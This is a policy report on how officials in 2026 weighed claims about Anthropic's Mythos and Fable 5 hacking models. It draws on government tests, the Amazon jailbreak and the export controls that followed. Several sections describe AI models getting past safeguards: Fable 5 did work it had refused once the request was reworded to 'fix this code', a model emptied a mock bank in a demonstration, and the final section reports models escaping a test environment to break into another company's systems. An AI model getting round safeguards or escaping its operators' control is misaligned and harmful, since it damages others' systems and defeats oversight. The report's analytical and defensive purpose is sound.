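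On the call in the Journal's story, Vance said the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments weren't equipped to defend. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives. He had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris 14 months earlier, but a White House briefing had helped to alarm him. The story does not say who gave the briefing. The same week, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had reached Mythos, whose release was restricted, through an outside vendor.

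On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* quoted a Trump adviser as saying that Wiles would hear Amodei out and "determine what is bullsh-t". A meeting is a poor way to do that. Wiles could judge whether the government could work with Amodei, but she would have had to take his word on how often an exploit failed.

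Anthropic needed allies in the administration. The Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was fighting the decision in court. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". The official may well be right, but the model could still be as dangerous as Anthropic said.

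Anthropic and OpenAI gave classified briefings to House Homeland Security staff in late April. Axios reports that OpenAI said it also briefed the White House and several other committees of both chambers that week. Around the same time, members of the Homeland Security committee attended a briefing on jailbroken models and saw how someone could use them to plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Republican, called it "very scary". His colleague Andy Ogles said that most of what they had seen was "readily off the shelf". Mythos Preview and the jailbroken models call for different policies. Only a few dozen organisations could use Mythos Preview, so restricting access to it could still help, but it was too late to restrict models that anyone could already buy.

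By early May the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access and had put the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in charge of its response. It was also considering an executive order to set up formal oversight of the most advanced models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared this to the process drugs go through before the Food and Drug Administration clears them. Allies of the administration were appalled. Some administration officials feared an overreaction, according to Ramkumar and colleagues.

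The order issued on 2 June was milder, asking companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier version reportedly gave the government 90 days, until companies lobbied against it. Ten days after the order was issued, the government used export controls against Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) argued in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that the United States now had a licensing regime it didn't want to admit to.

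Reviewing models before release would leave officials better informed, even if it never blocked a release. Government testers would have a model before customers did, so a minister could ask both them and the company about it. But 30 days is short, because METR's staff need at least a week or two for one set of time-horizon tests. A company that objects to the review can also decline to take part.

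### The bank demonstration

In June, Anthropic gave a closed-door demonstration of Mythos to Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) quotes the account he gave Punchbowl News. He said Anthropic told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty the accounts, "and then it went and did it", and that the model could also repair the flaw. Garbarino estimated that 95% of his colleagues "don't understand what the hell's going on". The News International's *It's scary* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is."

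Neither report describes the bank, which was presumably a mock-up, or makes clear which version of Mythos he saw. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Garbarino also said that a model had taken 30 seconds to produce a detailed plan for kidnapping a lawmaker. Punchbowl did not name that model, so the plan is not evidence of what Mythos can do.

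If the model worked without hidden help, the demonstration proved that it could carry out a whole theft on at least one system, from finding the flaw to moving the money. Anyone who thought chatbots could only talk about hacking would have had to change their mind. Legislators will probably also remember the emptied account longer than they would a benchmark score.

Like any demonstration, this one could not show how often the model fails. Suppose the presenters build five mock banks with different flaws, and the model has a 25% chance of robbing each one. It will rob at least one about 76% of the time, and the presenters can then show the congressman that robbery, which would look the same to him if the model never failed.

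It also could not show whether a real bank would have stopped the theft. Real banks delay unusual transfers, employ people to watch for intruders, and can sometimes reverse a payment. Whoever built the mock-up chose which of these obstacles to include and how well to hide the flaw.

Garbarino also could not tell whether Mythos was much better than earlier models, since an older model might have robbed the same bank if the flaw was easy enough to exploit. He could have asked Anthropic to let Claude Opus 4.6 try it too, which would have been cheap. He would have learned more from seeing the older model fail several times than from seeing Mythos succeed a second time.

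What he saw made Garbarino worry that somebody could also shut down a gas pipeline from home or increase the chlorine in a town's water. The theft was weak evidence for that, because industrial equipment differs from banking software. The British government had tested the model on something closer to the attacks he feared.

### London

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is an independent evaluation, although Anthropic had to grant access to the model. AISI first tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model had completed any of these before April 2025.

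Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

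Mythos Preview did not complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the equipment, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking the equipment itself.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to about 60%, using a 95% interval. If the true rate is p, the share of successes in ten attempts will usually fall within 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 10) of p. The interval contains every p for which the observed 30% is within that distance. The distance is about 19 percentage points at 11% and about 30 points at 60%, so 30% is just within reach of both.

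An official assessing whether a patient attacker could take over such a network would reach much the same answer at either end of the interval. Even at 11%, the low end, a model would have about a 69% chance of completing the attack at least once in ten independent attempts. The uncertainty matters more for estimating how many attacks a criminal gang could complete in a month, because the two ends of the interval would give very different numbers.

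The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked security tools that companies often use. The tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, and they gave it access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

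This evidence closely fits Vance's worry about small-town hospitals. It is much weaker evidence about the large banks whose heads met Bessent and Powell, since those banks have both defenders and money.

By late May, AISI had tested a newer version, with stronger results, which it published in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | 95% interval | Completed Cooling Tower |
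|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | never |

The rise from three completions to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, chance would split nine successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real. They are also relevant to Garbarino's fears about pipelines and water, although the Cooling Tower network was undefended too.

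Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the earlier version was internal and that Anthropic's partners received the stronger version in April. So the AISI report that officials read in mid-April was accurate about the version AISI had, but understated the capabilities of the model companies were already using. The same could easily happen in a 30-day review in Washington if a developer keeps improving a model while the government tests it.

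AISI also estimates how long a hacking task models can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above that trend, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a low token limit. AISI is now building harder tests with active defences.

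Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the government had already acted on AISI's findings. AISI advised organisations to install security updates promptly, control who has access and keep good logs. This advice follows from the test, because the networks the model took over were weak.

### Brussels and Berlin

Officials at most European agencies knew little more about Mythos than newspaper readers did. In April, POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about their contact with Anthropic, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given her staff meaningful insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with the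 company.

The European Commission did no better. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 May that it had held "like four or five meetings" with Anthropic (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its restricted hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office. This gave the Commission a partial substitute, since OpenAI said the model had abilities similar to those of Mythos.

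Several factors could explain the difference between London and Brussels. AISI had tested at least 16 models and had more than 100 technical staff. The AI Office had over 125 staff, but it had struggled to recruit specialists and fill senior posts. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, thought Anthropic might want only the best outside testers and as little risk of leaks as possible. Laura Caroli, who worked on the EU's AI Act, pointed out that Anthropic would have had binding obligations if it had put the model on the European market, which it had not. The White House also opposed wider access. Any of these might have been enough by itself, and the public record doesn't show which was decisive.

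Many members of the European Parliament treated the refusal as a question of sovereignty. Sandro Gozi said Europe could not rely on private companies, or on decisions taken elsewhere, to understand its own vulnerabilities. When a committee met to discuss AI and cybersecurity in early May, Anthropic's staff could not attend at short notice.

European officials could use AISI's public report to judge whether Anthropic's claims were broadly credible, but they needed access to the model to find flaws in their own systems. Repairs to common software such as Linux and Firefox protect European users too, but they do not fix flaws in a program that a German bank wrote for itself in the 1990s.

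At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June the company extended the scheme to 150 more organisations, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. The American export controls followed, and Chatham House wrote that the EU had lost its access within days. But the Commission's account suggests that the EU never had access. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

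Washington had lifted the controls the day before. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a new programme with three levels of access for security professionals. The programme covers Mythos 5.1 and later models. Anthropic's announcement names no EU body, so it does not show whether ENISA's staff have ever used one of these models.

### The charge of fear-based marketing

Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. But OpenAI also restricted its own hacking models, GPT-5.4-Cyber and then GPT-5.5-Cyber, which suggests it didn't see such caution as only a sales technique.

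David Sacks made a more modest argument on his podcast. He said people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", but that it wasn't one "as long as everyone does what they're supposed to do" and uses the tools to strengthen their defences. He expected defenders to keep up, and did not claim that the model was weak.

By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had repaired 75. Repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, so the share repaired has probably risen since. Once maintainers repair a flaw, every user still has to install the fix.

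Technical sceptics had better evidence. The lead developer of curl, a tool that countless programs use to transfer data, called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" in daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Mythos had found one minor security flaw in curl and about 20 other bugs, and the developer saw no evidence that it was any better at finding problems than earlier AI tools. But the developer acknowledges that those tools had searched curl first and found the easier bugs. Epoch AI considered curl one of the hardest tests anyone could have set. The result suggests that other models were already very good at finding flaws more than it suggests that Mythos was bad at it.

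The security startup AISLE gave small, cheap models the code containing the flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Prominent critics, including Gary Marcus and the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted the result widely.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE told the models which code to look at and gave them hints about the flaw. This matters because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and a small model recognises all ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The model will get a perfect score if it is shown only the ten flawed functions, but anyone who runs it on the whole program will get about 510 alarms, only ten of them real, and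 will have to pay people to check them all.

AISLE answered part of this objection in *System Over Model*, which describes a tool that searches whole programs without anyone choosing the passages first. The tool detected the same FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, even with a very small model. It also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These are better evidence because nobody at AISLE knew about them in advance. Unlike the maintainers, AISLE has a commercial reason to argue that a good system matters more than an expensive model.

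Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on many hacking benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. Some of those comparisons used the weaker internal version of Mythos, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Holding back a model costs a company sales, so it is more convincing than a boast. It can still be good publicity, especially when the announcement lists Apple, Microsoft and Google as partners. Anthropic probably benefited from the fear that Mythos caused, though the June export controls show that this fear could also hurt the company. Neither the benefit nor the harm helps much in deciding whether the claims about Mythos were true.

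### Which claims the tests supported

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), published on 22 May, provides the most useful check on the number of flaws. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had carefully checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587, or 90.6%, were real, but only 1,094, or 62.4%, were as serious as the model had estimated. If the rest are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. An official who repeated the figure of 6,202 would have overstated the number of serious flaws by more than half, though it would have been a much bigger mistake to think Anthropic had invented them.

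Project Glasswing's partners reported over ten thousand additional serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI found that publicly recorded serious flaws across 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, these organisations had suddenly started spending much more on finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget.

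The evidence on exploits is clearer. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether models can build working attacks. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The ability to build exploits also makes a model more useful for defence, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

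| What Anthropic said on 7 April | Outside evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a leap in building exploits | AISI's simulated attacks and Epoch AI's index | Supported |
| It found thousands of serious flaws | 1,094 confirmed out of 1,752 checked, in open-source software alone | Largely supported |
| It found flaws in every major operating system and browser | Public repairs to some of them, including Linux and Firefox | Plausible, only partly checked |
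| It surpasses all but the most skilled people | Mozilla compared it to elite security researchers; AISI's tests had no human opponents | Plausible |
| It is a leap in finding flaws | Partners found far more, but also spent far more; small models found some of the same flaws | Unsettled |
| The fallout could be severe if such abilities spread | AISI showed that weak networks are at risk, but did not test defended ones | A forecast that the tests could not settle |

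Officials who trusted Anthropic's briefings were therefore right about the ability that had led the company to restrict the model. They may have been too impressed by the number of flaws, which was the easiest figure to put in a headline.

Anthropic also predicted in April that other developers would soon have similar models. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders only a short head start. By late May, GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's company attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had, and within months a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was building complete attacks on its own.

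## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

By June 2026, officials in Washington had largely accepted Anthropic's April warnings that its Mythos models were dangerously good at hacking. On 9 June the company released two new models, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted organisations and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreigners, and the company switched them off for everyone.

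The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to work on software flaws in ways its safeguards were supposed to block. Officials, who had spent the spring judging Anthropic's claims about its own product, now had to judge another company's claims about it.

### From Amazon's warning to the order

Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon told Anthropic about the problem first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

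It is unclear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Their calls were strong confirmation if each company had found its own way past the safeguards, but added nothing if they had only heard about Amazon's report. Anthropic understood that the government had received just one potential jailbreak.

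Anthropic and the government disagree about almost everything that happened on Friday 12 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to act. One claimed the company had said Dario Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic replied that there was no retreat and that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Both versions are in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

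The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. as a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut everyone off. The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw a copy. According to the Reuters story, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

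It is uncertain whether the department had the power to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote access.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

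### Amazon's interests

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It also supplied much of Anthropic's computing power, sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and belonged to Project Glasswing. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic, because it develops its own AI models.

These roles gave Amazon reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet. As an investor, it could lose money if the government took Anthropic's best product off the market, though as a competitor it might gain. As a cloud provider, it wanted to protect its customers from hackers, and it would look very bad if a serious attack came to light after it had known of the weakness and said nothing. Officials could not tell from these motives whether Amazon was exaggerating. But because the warning put Amazon's own $13 billion investment at risk, it was harder to dismiss as a sales tactic than most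 of what companies tell officials.

Amazon's motives also mattered less because its researchers had written down what they asked and what the model did, so anyone with access to Fable 5 could repeat the experiment. Anthropic did not deny the result. The dispute was about how dangerous it was, and Amazon's good reputation could not settle that. Jassy thought the problem went beyond Anthropic, but the order covered only Anthropic's models.

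### "Review" and "fix"

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, has given the most detailed public account of the report, which Anthropic sent her for her opinion. She created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Amazon's researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote some new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Anthropic's older Opus models to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5 refused, but when they asked the models to "fix this code", it did. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

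An attacker can also learn from a repair. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. A script may also test the repair by attempting the attack. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). These are pieces of code that show how someone could exploit a flaw, and security teams write them every day.

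Fable 5 refused a request from Amazon's researchers, then did much of the same work when they reworded it. Anthropic later called the technique a bypass. Moussouris argues that none of this was a bypass, since defenders need a model to do exactly this work. She is right about what defenders need, but the researchers still got around a refusal. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and said that the researchers had got past the block only on requests within that margin.

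Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said the technique had identified a few minor, known flaws. It did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June. The omission made the finding sound somewhat milder than it was.

Anthropic picked Moussouris, so she was not a neutral choice. She says the company did not pay her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). On 15 June she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Amazon declined to discuss the report, so the public had to rely on her account and Anthropic's.

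### The government's case

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's version in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had got past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks was stepping back from day-to-day work by then, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), and he described his account as what he had come to believe from talking to others. He also accused Anthropic of not taking the danger seriously enough, eight months after accusing it of fear-mongering.

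An official can defend the order without claiming to know how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic had told the government that Mythos was too dangerous to release. A few days without Fable 5 would have done its users little harm compared with a wave of attacks on hospitals, so Anthropic could have paused access while everyone investigated the jailbreak. Anthropic's sources answer that the company never refused to fix anything and that nobody can assess a threat in 90 minutes without being told what it is. A person close to the company says that the government helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

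Some officials went much further, claiming, according to Fox Business, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. No published description of the report supports this. In Moussouris's account, Fable 5 did not combine flaws into a complete attack, which Mythos can do. A technique can get past one safeguard, for one kind of request, and leave everything else blocked. Officials may have reasoned instead that Fable 5 is Mythos with safeguards, so anyone who gets past one safeguard has Mythos.

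A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that officials needed to address the issue (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The official's wording doesn't make clear whether the tests came before the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026).

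Lutnick sent the letter about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, so any test of Amazon's finding before the order must have been very quick. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licences, but this kind of letter does not need their approval. Skipping their review saved time, but it also gave fewer people a chance to question the order.

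### What the jailbreak added

Officials needed to know whether asking Fable 5 to "fix this code" let a hacker do anything that the hacker could not already do with other models. If it did not, taking Fable 5 away would not make anyone safer.

Amodei and his colleagues raised this point on the Friday, and the company said in a statement that evening that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic published more tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic also asked eight models to produce the one exploit demonstration, and all eight succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

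Anthropic wanted its product back, and it did not publish how many attempts each model needed. But the government could have checked the claim by repeating Amazon's requests on the other models, which were on sale. Doing this with GPT-5.5 should have taken hours. Amazon's researchers had also tried Opus, so the report may already have contained part of the answer, though Moussouris does not say how well Opus did.

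Many security professionals agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, which nearly 150 people eventually signed. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block fable access* quotes the letter as saying that the Mythos models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report. They could speak from experience about what other models do, which was missing from the comparison, but not about what Amazon had found.

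The letter also claimed more than it needed to. The British government's testers had found that Mythos Preview was better than other models at carrying out long attacks, and Anthropic still says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 works even if Mythos is uniquely good, provided that Amazon's technique didn't unlock the abilities that make Mythos better than other models.

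The tests with weaker models do not quite prove this, because the flaws in Amazon's report were simple. Suppose testers try four combinations of model and request on ten easy flaws and ten hard ones.

| Model and request | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| An older model | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos 5 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Fable 5 with "fix this code", if the technique unlocks only routine help | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
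| Fable 5 with "fix this code", if the technique unlocks everything Mythos 5 can find | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

All four look the same on easy flaws. Anthropic's comparison therefore shows that Amazon had not demonstrated a new danger, but somebody still needed to try "fix this code" on software whose flaws older models miss. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though the government may have been able to run it, since the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks.

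### Scoring a jailbreak

Governments and companies had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. At the end of June, Anthropic proposed a four-criterion scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The last column of the table applies the scale to Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or existing tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts | Low, on the published evidence |
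| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many targets or kinds of attack | Fairly low: several pieces of code, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Middling: one plain request for the repairs, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known | High: any programmer might type it, and the press soon printed it |

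Anthropic has not said how to combine the four scores, and simply adding them could give very different risks the same total. If each criterion were scored from 0 to 3, Amazon's finding might get 0, 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6 out of 12. A secret technique that unlocked whole attacks on many kinds of target, but took a skilled team weeks to use, might get 3, 3, 0 and 0, which is also 6. An official would want to treat these two very differently. A technique that adds nothing to what hackers can already do isn't dangerous just because it is easy to find, so capability gain should probably come first, and the other criteria should matter only if there is some gain.

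Four days earlier, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published a separate proposal, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It recommends that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before choosing a response. One of its four criteria is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also while the model works independently for a long time. Anthropic's scale has no direct equivalent. This is a weakness because the attacks that make Mythos frightening take many steps.

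CNAS also mentions two earlier jailbreaks that make the reaction to Amazon's jailbreak look odd. In April the British testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Washington did not impose export controls, though OpenAI may have repaired the flaw before hackers could use it. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reported that the same testers had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic says no tester found a universal one, but anyone who read the card at release knew that experts could get past some of the safeguards.

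### The repair

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The classifier therefore seems to have hindered attackers very little, while programmers now get the weaker model more often. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would mainly hurt defenders, and later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails".

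According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes insufficient and asked for more. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a specific weakness. CAISI does not seem to have published its own view. That spring, officials had told it to pause its public reports, so outsiders know what the government's testers thought only from Anthropic, whose safeguards they were testing, and an unnamed official.

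Lutnick did not explain much in his announcement either. He cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that he wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

### Hostility towards Anthropic

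Many people suspected that the administration simply wanted to hurt Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier that year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* pointed out that officials left OpenAI's models alone, including Daybreak, a product with similar abilities to find and repair flaws. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether "something else" besides national security was behind the order. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution.

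An official told Axios, for *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had betrayed the people who gave it a second chance, and the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Like Hegseth's comment, these reactions became public after the order, so they show how officials felt but not necessarily why Lutnick acted. Bessent, who received Jassy's warning, had helped to bring Anthropic back into favour that spring. The controls lasted only 18 days and ended after technical changes, which would be unusual if the aim were to punish the company. By early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold while OpenAI staff held technical talks about its release.

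Besides the jailbreak, officials were worried about Chinese access to Anthropic's models. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House partly suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had cleared a list of 111 organisations with the government and then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut off a global telecoms company's access soon after the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

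If that is right, Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to do something some of them already wanted, and no comparison with GPT-5.5 would have changed the NSA's mind. It would also explain why Lutnick stressed foreign military intelligence in his letter. But Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak. Officials could also have addressed Chinese access by having a few doubtful organisations removed from the Mythos list, without taking Fable 5 away from the public.

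Misreading and distrust probably both contributed. Officials who thought the jailbreak had released Mythos's full abilities had misread it, a mistake they could have made without any hostility. Distrust helps explain why they didn't correct it when Amodei told them that other models could do the same. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a report that they were unmoved because they felt they already had "proof". Amodei had an obvious interest in making the claim, so officials had good reason not to take his word for it, but they could have asked CAISI to check it that weekend and lifted the order if he was right.

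The government could still settle some of this by publishing what threat it saw and whether other models posed the same threat, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggested. Members of Congress raised questions about the order in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. At the July hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House.

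The order may also affect what companies tell officials in future. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. Companies have also learned that reporting a jailbreak can help take a rival's best product off the market for weeks. Amazon probably did not expect that when Jassy spoke to Bessent, but the next company to report one will know it can happen, so officials should be more suspicious of its motives than they needed to be of Amazon's.

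## Loss-of-control incidents in 2026: learning of the risk from the developers

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Officials cannot judge this risk by typing the same requests into different companies' models and comparing the answers, as they could have done to check Amazon's warning about Fable 5. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents nine days later. Most of what officials know about these events comes from the two companies or from reviewers to whom the companies gave access.

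### Why this risk is harder to convey than hacking

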